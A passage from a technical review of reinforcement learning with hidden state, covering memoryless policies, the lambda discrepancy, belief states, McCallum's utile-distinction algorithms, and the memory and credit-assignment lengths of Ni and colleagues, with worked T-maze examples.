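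Whitehead and Ballard found that the agent never settles on a policy. While it moves back and forth between states 2 and 3, it gets no reward, so the shared estimate falls. Once that estimate drops below the older estimate for state 4, the agent goes right again. It then reaches the goal through state 5, which raises the shared estimate again.

Learning from full returns avoids the mistake. The shared estimate becomes 3,024, the average of 2,048 and 4,000, and is still wrong for both states. But the estimate for state 4 no longer depends on it, so state 4 gets its true value of 3,200 and the agent in state 3 keeps going right.

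Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, one-step temporal-difference learning, known as TD(0), converges to the solution of

V(X) = Σₛ P(s | X) [ R(s) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s) V(X′) ]

Here X is an observation and P(s | X) is the long-run share of visits to X on which the hidden state is s. R(s) is the expected reward in s, and P(X′ | s) is the probability that the next observation is X′, both under π. In the corridor equation, for example, P(s | X) is ½ for states 2 and 5. In effect, TD(0) learns the values of a different world, where the environment picks the hidden state at random each time the agent sees X. Singh and colleagues argued that the value of an observation should instead be the average true value of the hidden states that produce it, Σₛ P(s | X) V(s). For the shared observation in the corridor, this average is 3,024, the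 same value that full returns give.

They proved a similar result for Q-learning when the agent explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action:

Q(X, a) = Σₛ P(s | X, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(X′, a′) ]

In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the same Q-values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. When states are hidden, the Q-values depend on how the agent explores, because exploration affects P(s | X, a), the probability that the agent is in hidden state s when it observes X and takes action a.

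In the two-state problem, a learner that takes A on 90% of steps while exploring spends 90% of its time in the state where B is right, so B earns 0.8 on average and A earns −0.8. Q-learning converges to Q(B) = 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 and Q(A) = −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4. The learner therefore learns to always take B, with a predicted return of 8, but this policy's actual return is −8 at best. If it had mostly taken B while exploring, it would have learned to always take A, with the same result.

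### How far longer returns help

Loch and Singh, in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, argued that researchers had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from such results, because the proofs described worst cases and covered only methods without eligibility traces. They tried Sarsa(λ), which resembles Q-learning but updates each estimate using the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the best one. It also keeps a trace for each observation-action pair.

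Loch and Singh's explanation of why traces help fits the corridor. When hidden states share an estimate, experience from each state can push it toward a different value. The ambiguity may resolve a few steps later, and a trace lets an action's estimate reflect those later events. Loch and Singh suspected that each problem has a minimum λ at which traces last long enough to do this. In the corridor, an agent that nearly always steps right stops preferring to turn back from state 3 once λ is above about 0.26.

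They tested the method on four problems, with λ = 0.9. In a grid maze, the agent could see only the eight squares around it. Its learned policy took a total of 416 steps from the 46 possible starting squares, compared with 404 for the best policy with access to the agent's position. In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, the agent reached the goal within 251 steps on 77% of trials. Earlier methods that tracked a belief state succeeded on at most 58.6%, although the best of them took a median of 51 steps, compared with 73 for the learned policy.

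Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The agent can't simply choose the best action for one observation at a time, because each choice affects which hidden states it is in when it sees the other observations. The grid maze has 30 distinct observations and four actions, giving about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ deterministic policies. Littman had found the best of them with a computationally intensive search, and Sarsa(λ) found the same one. Littman's proof doesn't rule out such success on particular problems.

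Even the best memoryless policy may be poor. In the other two problems, Loch and Singh could try every deterministic memoryless policy and confirm that Sarsa(λ) had found the best. One was a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a penalty square. The other was Chrisman's shuttle problem, where a spacecraft carries supplies between two stations. They then let the agent use its last one or two observations as well. The average rewards per step were:

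| Policy | 4 × 3 grid | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | 0.024 | 1.02 |
| Random memoryless policy learned by Williams and Singh | 0.047 | not tested |
| Current observation and the one before | 0.112 | 1.37 |
| Current observation and the two before | 0.112 | 1.80 |
| Best belief-state method they cited | 0.12 | 1.81 |

In the grid, three squares look the same, and one of them is next to the penalty square. The best fixed choice is to go north in all three. This is safe beside the penalty square, but elsewhere the agent bumps into a wall until it happens to slip sideways. Randomising the choice nearly doubles the reward. Remembering a single observation more than quadruples it, bringing it close to the belief-state method's reward.

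An agent can therefore fall short because its best memoryless policy is poor, or because it doesn't find that policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculated both losses exactly for one control problem. The agent tries to hold a visible quantity v near zero while a hidden quantity keeps pushing it away. A memoryless policy can only push back in proportion to v, with strength k. The best k is 1.65, which performs 10.4% worse than the ideal controller. But the average one-step learning update keeps increasing k until it reaches 24.8, where performance is another 35% worse.

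The learner pushes back too hard because it overestimates the penalty for being away from zero. The hidden push makes v linger at high or low values, but the learner's value function depends only on v, so it counts all this lingering as an effect of v itself. At the best policy, the estimated penalty rises about 15 times as steeply as the real one.

Longer returns correct this only if λ is high enough. The excess cost stays near a third up to λ = 0.95 and falls to 1–2% by λ = 0.99. The λ needed depends on how long the hidden influence lasts. Gözel's rough rule is to look ahead two to three times as long as the influence takes to fade.

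Access to past readings didn't have the same effect. Gözel trained neural networks with PPO, a standard method, giving some only the current reading and others the last 32. At λ = 0.9, the median costs were 0.3175 with one reading and 0.3165 with 32. At λ = 0.99, they were 0.2338 and 0.2265. The best possible memoryless policy has a cost of 0.2196, and no network did better, even though 32 readings contain enough information to estimate the hidden push.

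This evidence comes from one family of tasks and one learning algorithm, without recurrent networks. An earlier program by Gözel did benefit from stacked readings at λ = 0.9. The calculations describe the average update and do not prove that a learner ends up where they predict. The runs do show that an agent can have the information it needs in its input but still fail to learn to use it.

### Disagreement as a sign of missing memory

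One-step updates and full returns give different answers in the corridor because two states look alike. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turned this disagreement into a test that an agent can run without knowing anything about the hidden states. The agent learns action values for the same policy at two settings of λ and measures how far apart they are:

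Λ = ‖ Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂ ‖

The double bars stand for a weighted overall size of the differences, such as the root mean square. If the observations have the Markov property, every λ gives the same values, so the lambda discrepancy Λ is zero.

For example, suppose a memoryless agent in a T-maze without discounting turns left at the junction two-thirds of the time. Full returns give the left-pointing sign a value of ⅔ and the right-pointing sign ⅓. One-step updates give both signs a value of ½, because both lead to the same corridor and then to a junction worth ½. If the agent stores the sign in one bit of memory, the two methods agree.

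They also agree if the memoryless agent turns left exactly half the time, since both signs are then worth ½. Allen and colleagues proved that if any memoryless policy produces a discrepancy, almost all do, so a small random change to the policy should reveal it. In the coin-toss maze, the discrepancy is zero for every policy, which is correct because memory can't help there. Allen and colleagues also proved that a problem is equivalent to an ordinary MDP when the states behind each observation always occur in the same proportions, whatever came before.

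Some problems that require memory also have zero discrepancy for every policy. In one that Allen and colleagues call Parity Check, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then has to choose between up and down. Up is right after red and pink or after blue and cyan, and down is right after the other two pairs. Neither colour is informative without the other, so every observation has an expected return of zero at any λ. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues believe that problems like this are rare.

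A discrepancy shows that memory is missing but not what the agent should store. The agent can learn what to store by adjusting its memory to shrink the discrepancy. Allen and colleagues first did this on small problems where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. They generated random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy and tuned a small memory to reduce that discrepancy. Agents that then learned to act with this memory received more reward than agents without it.

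For larger problems, they trained a recurrent network with two value estimates, one for each λ, and added the squared difference between them to the quantity that training minimises. They compared it with an ordinary recurrent network on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, where the agent has to test rocks with an unreliable sensor and collect the good ones. With the added term, the network learned faster and reached a higher final score on all four, over 30 runs each. In the larger RockSample, the agents without it learned to leave the grid immediately for a reward of 10 and never learned to do better. On small classic problems, the extra term made little difference because both networks were close to optimal.

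The theory applies to value estimates that have converged. During training, some of the disagreement arises because the two estimates have not yet converged, so the experiments provide better evidence than the proofs do that the method works in practice. Tao and colleagues later included the method as one of the three memory methods in their benchmark.

The discrepancy can also arise when the agent lacks information that it doesn't need to act well. For example, a T-maze agent that remembers the sign and always turns correctly still can't tell the corridor squares apart by sight, although they lie at different distances from the reward. With L = 10 and γ = 0.9, one-step updates give the corridor a value of about 0.47, while full returns give it about 0.59. The agent could remove the discrepancy by learning to count squares, but counting wouldn't improve its turns.

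## What has to be remembered

A T-maze agent that remembers the sign but can't count squares turns correctly every time, even though it has discarded nearly all of its history. Its single bit is a sufficient memory, meaning that some policy that uses only the current observation and the memory state has as high an expected return as the best policy that uses the full history.

A stricter definition requires the observation and memory state together to predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. That restores the Markov property, so methods such as Q-learning work as they would in an ordinary MDP. The single bit doesn't meet this standard, since an agent with only that bit and its current observation can't predict whether the next square is more corridor or the junction. A memory that meets the standard is always enough for acting well, though one that predicts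 rather little can also be enough.

A memory must also contain what the agent will need later. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* gives the example of a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, and then waits. Its action while waiting is the same whatever it saw, but it has to remember both facts, which take 2 bits. It needs only 1 bit after the grasp and none after the placement. If the slot will come into view again before the placement, the robot doesn't need to remember which slot to use.

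Two histories are compatible, meaning they can share a memory state, if they require the same action now and after any sequence of events that could follow both. If compatibility is transitive, the smallest memory that reproduces a given expert's behaviour has one state for each group of compatible histories. In the T-maze, the agent only has to remember one bit, from the sign until the turn.

### Belief states

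The full history is always sufficient. An agent that knows the transition and observation functions can condense it into a belief state, where b(s) is the probability of hidden state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum uses the old probabilities to give the probability of reaching each state s′ after the action. Multiplying by O(a, s′, o) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1.

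In the T-maze, the agent's belief before it looks at the sign is ½ for "start square, sign left" and ½ for "start square, sign right". When it sees a left-pointing sign, the first probability becomes 1 and the second 0. Each forward move shifts all the probability forward one square. The observation "corridor" doesn't change the belief, because it is equally likely whichever way the sign pointed. At the junction, the agent is still certain that the sign pointed left.

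Now suppose the agent misreads the sign one time in ten. After a "left" reading, its belief in left is 0.9, and it is still 0.9 at the junction. If the agent could take a second, independent reading and got "left" again, its belief would rise to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If it got "right" instead, its belief would return to ½, and it could forget both readings.

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard et al., 2026) describes the belief as a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions. This means two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, so the agent has no reason to act differently after them.

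The best achievable value is a function of the belief. At the junction, let p be the probability that the sign pointed left. Turning left is worth p and turning right is worth 1 − p, so the value is max(p, 1 − p), whose graph is V-shaped. As McCallum recounts in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, Smallwood and Sondik showed that convex, piecewise-linear functions like this one can approximate the optimal value of any POMDP as closely as desired.

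A belief state is still awkward for a learner to use. The agent needs a model to update it, and the belief state has one dimension per hidden state, which McCallum calls unwieldy. With L = 10, the T-maze belief state has 24 probabilities. Most of them track the agent's position in the corridor, which the agent doesn't need to know.

### Windows and finite memories

A simpler option is to keep the last k steps and discard everything older. Such a window requires no model, but it has to reach back to the relevant event. The options compare as follows for an agent at the T-maze junction, with L = 10:

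| Memory | What the agent holds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 12 observations, 11 actions | grows with every step |
| Belief state | 24 probabilities | requires a model |
| Window | the last 12 observations | useless if one step shorter |
| One bit | the sign's direction | requires a rule for when to write |

A window is hard to learn from because it can contain so many different histories. A T-maze where the agent can move in all four compass directions has 4 observations and 4 actions, so each step has up to 16 combinations. Ten steps allow 16¹⁰ histories, or about 10¹². An agent that took 1,000 steps a second would need about 35 years to experience each of them once. The walls rule out many of these histories, but a learner that treats each one as a separate state still has far more to learn than which way the sign pointed.

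A window can be too long even when it includes everything relevant. Brafman and Shani tested Sarsa(λ) in two mazes where the last two steps always resolve the ambiguity. With perfect sensors, the average reward in one maze was 0.32 with the current observation alone, 1.53 with a window of two and 0.98 with a window of three. The longest window contained all the information in the shorter ones, so the drop came from the difficulty of learning with it. In the other maze, the extra step reduced the reward slightly, from 1.53 to 1.49.

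The right memory length may also vary from place to place. The T-maze agent needs no memory in the corridor but needs eleven earlier observations at the junction. McCallum points out in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* that even a designer who knows the longest memory a task requires must, with a fixed window, use that length at every step, including steps that need less.

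A finite memory can hold an event indefinitely. The agent sets a bit when it sees the sign and leaves it unchanged until the turn, whether the corridor is ten squares long or ten thousand. This works however much the agent wanders, whereas a window contains a different history for every route. When Brafman and Shani replaced the two-step window with the current observation and a single bit that the agent could flip, the average rewards in the two mazes were 1.27 and 1.47, compared with 1.53 in both for the window. But the agent had to learn when to flip the bit, while a window records events automatically.

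### Predicting observations or predicting reward

An agent without a model has to discover which distinctions to store. Chrisman's perceptual distinctions approach learns a POMDP from experience and adds a hidden state when doing so improves the prediction of observations. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) proposed adding a state only when it improves the prediction of future reward. McCallum called such distinctions utile distinctions.

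Changes to the T-maze can favour either rule. Suppose a randomly chosen painting hangs on the start square, with a copy at the junction. Chrisman's rule favours storing the painting because remembering it helps the agent predict what it will see. Under McCallum's rule, the agent ignores the painting because it doesn't affect the reward. With a thousand possible paintings, Chrisman's rule would use much more memory.

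The sign, by contrast, predicts no later observation, because the episode ends with the turn. A rule based only on observations would therefore discard the one fact the agent needs to remember, unless the agent also counted its reward as an observation.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory* measures how much extra information a learner may store if it has to identify hidden facts that don't affect its actions. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass changes how the arm moves but not what the expert does, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything about it. Policies trained only to copy the expert carried at most 0.10 bits of memory during the grasp. When policies also had to identify the mass from the same memory, they carried between 2.25 and 8.71 bits, depending on the number of possible masses. These policies learned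 by imitation, so the result shows that such a small memory is attainable but not that an agent could learn it from rewards.

Chrisman had conjectured that a learner couldn't add only the memory distinctions that affect reward. McCallum presented his first algorithm as a refutation.

### Splitting states

That algorithm, Utile Distinction Memory (UDM), starts with one internal state for each observation. It then repeats these steps:

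1. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and records its actions, observations and rewards.
2. It adjusts the probabilities in its model to fit the record. For this it uses the Baum–Welch procedure, which alternates between estimating which hidden states occurred and re-estimating the probabilities from them.
3. It calculates the return that followed each step, using only the rewards it actually received. McCallum avoided value estimates here because aliasing may have corrupted them.
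4. For each internal state, it groups the returns by the state the agent came from and the action it took next. It calculates a confidence interval for the mean of each group, x̄ ± t·s/√n, where x̄ is the average return, s the standard deviation, n the number of cases and t a constant that sets the confidence level.
5. If two intervals for the same action don't overlap, knowing where the agent came from helps to predict the return. The agent splits the state into copies, and each copy receives the incoming transitions that had similar returns.

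McCallum tested UDM in a maze shaped like an M, where the agent senses only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. Three legs run down from a corridor at the top, and the goal is at the bottom of the middle one. The squares halfway down the legs look identical, but the agent must go down in the middle leg and up in the outer two. UDM ended with two internal states for these three squares, one for the middle leg and one for both outer legs. It didn't separate the outer squares because that would not have helped it predict reward.

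In the T-maze, UDM would have to start at the sign and work forward. If the agent turns left two-thirds of the time, left-sign runs have a higher average return than right-sign runs. The agent starts with a single "corridor" state, whose returns differ according to which sign the agent has just left, so UDM splits it. Later rounds can extend the distinction along the corridor towards the junction. But if the agent turned left exactly half the time, UDM would find nothing to split, and the lambda discrepancy would also be zero.

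The method needs a lot of experience, because each round requires a new record and often reveals only one or two useful splits. In two small mazes, it took about 1,500 and 2,500 steps to learn a perfect policy. It hadn't solved two others after 10,000 steps.

McCallum got much faster learning by keeping the raw experience. His Nearest Sequence Memory stores every step in a long chain. To choose an action, it finds the past moments whose preceding steps match the agent's recent steps for longest, and averages their value estimates. It solved the four mazes in 74, 153, 238 and 395 steps. On Chrisman's shuttle problem, it learned a good policy in under 1,000 steps, while Chrisman's method took almost 8,000. McCallum's explanation is that a learner with raw records can sort them again when it discovers a distinction between hidden states, whereas a learner that keeps only averages has already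 mixed those experiences together and can't separate them.

However, Nearest Sequence Memory doesn't test whether a matching detail is relevant, and its shuttle policy wasn't quite optimal. In one run, the shuttle made two unnecessary turns before it first docked. It repeated them on every approach for several trials, until a random action showed that it could dock without them.

### A tree over recent events

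McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, combined the raw records with a test for relevance. The method, Utile Suffix Memory (USM), keeps the chain of experiences and sorts them with a tree. The first layer of branches divides them by the current observation, the second by the action before it, the third by the observation before that, and so on. Each leaf is one of the agent's internal states and has its own action values. The deeper the leaf, the more history its state depends on.

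A fringe of trial branches sits below the leaves, but the agent doesn't yet use them to choose actions. USM estimates a return for each stored experience by adding the reward that followed to the discounted value of the next leaf. It then compares the estimates in a fringe branch with those in the leaf above it, for the action that the leaf currently recommends. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it can detect differences that don't show up in the averages. If the distributions differ significantly, the branch becomes a real leaf and a new fringe grows beneath it.

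Brafman and Shani used a version of USM as the history-based method in their tests with noisy sensors. With perfect sensors, it did about as well in their first maze as Sarsa(λ) with the best fixed window. In the second maze it earned 1.75, compared with 1.53 for Sarsa(λ). Brafman and Shani had changed USM's test to compare fringe branches with each other and to consider every action, so these figures don't measure the performance of McCallum's exact method. USM's main advantage also mattered little in these mazes, because a window of two steps was long enough everywhere.

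USM treats each observation as a whole, but McCallum's fourth algorithm, U-Tree, divides it into features, such as an object's distance and colour. Each branching point in the tree uses one feature from one moment, such as the distance to the object two steps ago. The agent can therefore ignore irrelevant parts of both its current observation and its past.

McCallum, in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with slower and faster trucks. The agent can't control its speed. It can hear a fast truck honking close behind, but otherwise it senses only the place it is looking at. It can look ahead in its own lane or either neighbouring one, look back, or move into the lane it is looking at. The agent loses 10 points for scraping past a slower truck and 1 point for each step with a fast truck honking behind it. It earns 0.1 for any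 other step.

The task has more than 21,000 world states and 2,500 different sensor readings, and some situations require a memory of three steps. A fixed three-step window could hold 2,500³, or about 16 billion, different sequences of readings. U-Tree learned a policy with only 143 internal states, and it performed better than one that an expert had spent two hours writing by hand. That is a weak baseline, but the small number of states shows how much detail a reward-based test can remove.

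### Hard cases for the reward criterion

A reward-based test can only find a distinction that changes the returns it compares. In the Parity Check task, neither of the two colours predicts the return alone. UDM looks back one state at a time and requires each split to be useful by itself, so it fails on such problems, as McCallum acknowledged.

USM can solve them if its fringe is deep enough to include both colours. The test can then compare experiences that followed red and pink with those that followed blue and pink, and the same choice has opposite results in the two groups. But with 4 observations and 4 actions, extending the fringe one more step back can multiply the number of branches by 16.

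The same depth limit applies to remembering a single old event. In the basic T-maze with L = 10, a leaf for "junction" would need 22 further layers to reach the sign, because actions and observations alternate. The layers in between show no difference in return, so a fringe even one layer too short would not detect the sign's effect. The tree would stay small here despite its depth, since the agent can only move forward and each layer has a single branch until the last. But if the agent can wander, each route from the sign to the junction has its own branch. Brafman and Shani point out that such methods can't group these routes together, although the same event explains the outcome of all of them.

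*Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Based on Utile Suffix Memory* (Pchelkin, 2003) describes a variant by Breslow that doesn't need a deep fringe. It extends the tree below any leaf where the best action isn't clearly better than the second best. In the T-maze, the two turns would look equally good until the tree reached back to the sign. If a hidden coin toss decided the reward instead, the turns would always look equally good, and the rule would keep adding branches that didn't help the agent choose.

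A reward-based test has nothing to compare until the agent has received some reward. Pchelkin built a maze with one-way squares, where a random walk from a typical square would take about 980 million steps on average to reach the goal. Only two squares looked alike, but USM with its original exploration methods couldn't learn to tell them apart and didn't reach the goal unless it happened to start nearby.

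Pchelkin then gave the agent an internal reward for trying actions it had rarely taken. In the run he illustrates, the agent learned to tell the two squares apart within 2,300 steps and reached the goal by step 2,900. The distinction helped the agent predict whether it would reach unfamiliar squares before it helped predict any external reward. A rule based on predicting observations could also be used from the start, which gives Chrisman's approach an advantage when rewards are rare.

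Two situations may also differ in value but have the same best action. McCallum proved that an agent may need to distinguish such situations while learning, even though its final policy treats them the same. In his example, two places look alike and require the same action, but one leads to a larger reward and is slightly further away. With invented numbers, suppose the places are worth 5 and 10, and reaching them carries penalties of 1 and 2. The agent should choose the second, for a total of 8 instead of 4. But if the places share a value estimate of 7.5, the totals appear to be 6.5 and 5.5, so the agent chooses the first.

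As in Whitehead and Ballard's corridor, the error comes from bootstrapping, and learning from full returns would avoid it. For an agent that bootstraps, McCallum's utile distinction test separates states if their best actions or their values differ, and merges them otherwise. He suspected that these were exactly the distinctions needed for learning but had no proof.

Merging memory states is risky if they are the agent's only record of the past. Once a T-maze agent turns correctly every time, the test, strictly applied, would merge the two versions of each corridor square, and the agent would reach the junction without remembering the sign. USM doesn't have this problem, because the sign remains in the chain of raw experience and the tree can use it at the junction. A memory that the agent updates only from its previous contents has to preserve the distinction along the whole corridor, even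 though it makes no difference until the junction.

### The value of an observation

A statistical test shows only whether a distinction is relevant. In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much each observation is worth to a later decision. In their example, a robot has to look at the connectors behind a panel before unplugging them, because hundreds of steps later it must put each cable back in the right socket.

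Let U(A | B) be the expected return, given information B, if the agent chooses its next action using only information A and then continues optimally. The value of some further information T is the improvement that it brings:

Λ(T; A | B) = U(A ∪ T | B) − U(A | B)

At the T-maze junction, the agent earns 1 if it has seen the sign and ½ on average if it hasn't. Seeing the sign therefore raises its reward by ½ on average. That gain falls to 0.1 if the sign points left 90% of the time, and to 0 if a coin toss decides the reward.

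Parity Check again needs special treatment, because each colour is useless by itself. Strauss and colleagues choose which later observations to leave out so that the one being evaluated gets its highest possible value. When they evaluate the first colour, they keep the second, so remembering the first lets the agent know the answer instead of guessing. The second colour also gets full credit, because the first is already available. If a later sign only repeats an earlier one, they leave out the repetition and credit the original.

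The two colours together get more credit than the reward they make possible, so counting the credit as extra reward would inflate the agent's value estimates. Strauss and colleagues instead use the credit to calculate a minimum value for the action that obtained the observation. They prove that this minimum never exceeds the true optimal value when the quantities are exact. An action such as looking behind the panel could then gain value directly from the decision it helped, without the reward having to pass back through hundreds of intermediate estimates.

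The agent can use the same measure to choose which stored observations to retrieve. It would pick the set with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for each item. In the T-maze corridor, the best set is empty because none of the stored observations would improve the next move.

Strauss and colleagues have not yet implemented the value estimates or the new learning target. They plan to estimate the values from stored runs by hiding parts of each history, so they would not need to collect separate runs without the observation. Errors are a serious concern because the method repeatedly picks the highest of several noisy estimates, which could set the minimum too high. An observation may also get too little credit if the agent's later actions reveal it. In the two-lane T-maze, for example, an agent that had chosen its lane by the sign would lose nothing by forgetting the sign,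 because its lane would reveal what the sign had shown.

Their pilot experiment tested only a retrieval mechanism, trained with PPO. In a maze with a remembered cue, the agent with retrieval reached an average return of 0.95 after 590,000 steps, while a version without it took 1.38 million. The version without retrieval could see at most its last five inputs, but it solved the task by using its own behaviour as memory. It learned to wait for a length of time that depended on the cue, or to keep turning aside and back in a way that showed which cue it had seen.

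### When a short memory provably suffices

An agent with a model can update its belief state with simple arithmetic, but choosing the best action for each belief is hard in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves more than a given return. If future rewards are discounted, an algorithm can approximate the best return because distant rewards hardly count, but the calculation can still be enormous.

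These are worst-case results, and several theorems identify easier classes of problem. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022), Efroni, Jin and colleagues studied environments where the last m steps always reveal the hidden state. For example, a few video frames together show which way a ball is moving. Their learning algorithms need an amount of data that grows exponentially with m but not with the length of the task. The result is useful when m is small, such as 4, but less so for the T-maze, which requires 12 observations when L = 10 and one more for each extra corridor square.

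Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), don't require the window to identify the state exactly. They assume that different beliefs lead to measurably different observations:

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ c ‖b − b′‖₁

Here Ob gives the probability of each observation under belief b, the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences, and c is a positive constant. Under this condition, new observations steadily correct a wrong belief, so the distant past stops mattering. A nearly optimal policy then needs only a window whose length grows logarithmically with the number of states and the length of the task, and an algorithm can find such a policy in slightly more than polynomial time. The T-maze violates the condition because, in the corridor, an agent that is certain of left and one that is certain of right expect the same observations, so c would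 have to be 0.

A memory trace can reach further back than a window of the same size. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade analysed this method in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025). The agent keeps a running average of its observations:

zₜ = ηzₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)oₜ

In the T-maze, z has four numbers, one for each observation, however long the corridor is. With η = 0.9 and L = 10, the number for the sign is 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ at the junction, or about 0.03, which is small but enough to tell left from right. With L = 100 it is about 0.000002, and the agent would need a policy that responds to tiny differences. Eberhard and colleagues proved that in some environments, learning with traces requires far less data than learning with windows.

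Zhao and colleagues explain why more general memories of this kind often work. In a linear recurrent network, the new memory state is a matrix times the old one, plus a term that depends on the latest input. The belief update isn't linear, but it can become so if the agent stores logarithms. With w for the logarithms of the unnormalised probabilities, the update is

w′ = log(T exp(w)) + log(likelihood of o in each state)

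where T is the matrix of transition probabilities for the chosen action. If every action moves each state to a different state with certainty, T only rearranges the entries of w. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, leaving a linear rule that reproduces the belief exactly. For the agent that misreads the sign one time in ten, each "left" reading adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds of left, and each corridor square adds 0.

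Zhao and colleagues also allowed each transition to lead somewhere other than its usual next state, with a small probability proportional to ε. Their linear filter gives old evidence slightly less weight at each step so that it can recover after an unusual transition. They proved that its long-run rate of errors in identifying the state is at most of order ε log(1/ε), which is also the order for the exact belief. Unlike the exact result for perfectly predictable transitions, the proof for agents that choose actions assumes that no two states have identical observation probabilities, so it doesn't cover the T-maze corridor.

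Both results show that a suitable linear memory exists, with one number per hidden state, but they don't show that training will find it. In a game with 12 positions on a ring and four unreliable beacons, agents that used the exact belief earned the most reward, and those with a filter built from the game's true probabilities also did well. Agents that learned a linear memory from scratch earned less, including one whose memory held 256 numbers instead of 12.

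More randomness makes memory less valuable as well as harder to maintain. In a two-state version of the problem, Zhao and colleagues consider the case where the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the present state. The exact belief then depends only on the latest observation, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier ones.

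## Memory and credit assignment as separate demands

A driver who leaves a car in a large car park has to remember where it is when they return. Remembering is the only difficulty, because it is obvious why forgetting the spot makes the search longer. But someone who gets a rash after a week of unfamiliar meals may remember every meal and still not know which one caused it.

Memory lets an agent use a distant past event in its current decision, while temporal credit assignment identifies which distant past action led to a reward. Both involve long gaps, and many tasks test them together, so a failure doesn't show which ability the agent lacked. Ni and colleagues separated the two by defining a memory length and a credit assignment length.

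### Memory lengths

Let h be the agent's full history at some step, and let hₙ be its last n observations with the actions between them. Let a be the next action, r the reward for it and o′ the next observation. Each memory length is the smallest n for which an equation holds for every history:

- Reward memory length: E[r | h, a] = E[r | hₙ, a]. The last n observations predict the average next reward as well as the full history does.
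- Transition memory length: Pr(o′ | h, a) = Pr(o′ | hₙ, a). The last n observations predict the next observation as well as the full history does.
- Policy memory length: π(a | h) = π(a | hₙ). The policy π may have access to more, but nothing older than the last n observations affects its actions.
- Value memory length: Q(h, a) = Qₙ(hₙ, a). The last n observations predict the whole return after action a, provided the agent then follows π.

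The current observation counts as the first, so a memory length of 1 means that the agent needs no memory. In the forward-only T-maze with L = 10, the optimal policy has a memory length of 12, because the agent must remember the sign when it reaches the junction. The reward memory length is also 12, because an agent with only the last 11 observations would expect a reward of ½ from either turn. The transition memory length is 10, because the agent needs ten "corridor" observations in a row to be sure that the junction comes next.

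Ni and colleagues proved that, for an optimal policy with the shortest possible memory,

policy memory ≤ value memory ≤ max(reward memory, transition memory)

The first inequality holds because an agent that can work out the action values from its last n observations can also pick the best action from them. The second comes from writing the value as a sum of future rewards, each of which depends on the reward rule, the transitions and the agent's later choices. If the agent's choices look back m observations, a choice at the next step reaches only m − 1 observations back from the current one. The value memory is then at most the largest of the reward memory, the transition memory and m − 1. Since m is at most the value memory, m − 1 can't be the largest of the three, so the limit is set by the reward memory or the transition memory.

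The theorem is useful because a researcher can often determine the reward and transition lengths from a task's rules without finding the optimal policy. It also gives a quick proof that an ordinary MDP has an optimal memoryless policy, since both lengths are at most 1 in an MDP.

### Credit assignment length

For credit, Ni and colleagues look forward from an action instead of back from a reward. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy. An action is greedy if it has the highest expected return over the rest of the episode. The credit assignment length of a history is the smallest n for which some greedy action a* satisfies

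Gₙ(h, a*) > Gₙ(h, a′) for every non-greedy action a′

The credit assignment length at a given history is the number of steps the best action takes to earn a higher total reward than the alternatives. If every mistake lowers the reward immediately, the length is 1. If the first choice matters but the only reward comes at step T, the length is T. A policy's credit assignment length is the longest among the histories it can reach, and a task's is the shortest among its optimal policies.

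The definition counts the steps until the best action first pulls ahead in total reward, but that action may fall behind again later. Suppose the best action leads to rewards of 1, −5 and 10, and the alternative leads to three rewards of 0. The best action is ahead after one step, behind after two and ahead again after three. Its credit assignment length is 1, yet an agent that added up two steps of reward would choose the wrong action.

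### Four tasks

Ni and colleagues built a passive and an active T-maze to separate memory length from credit assignment length. In both, the agent can move in four directions and an episode lasts T steps.

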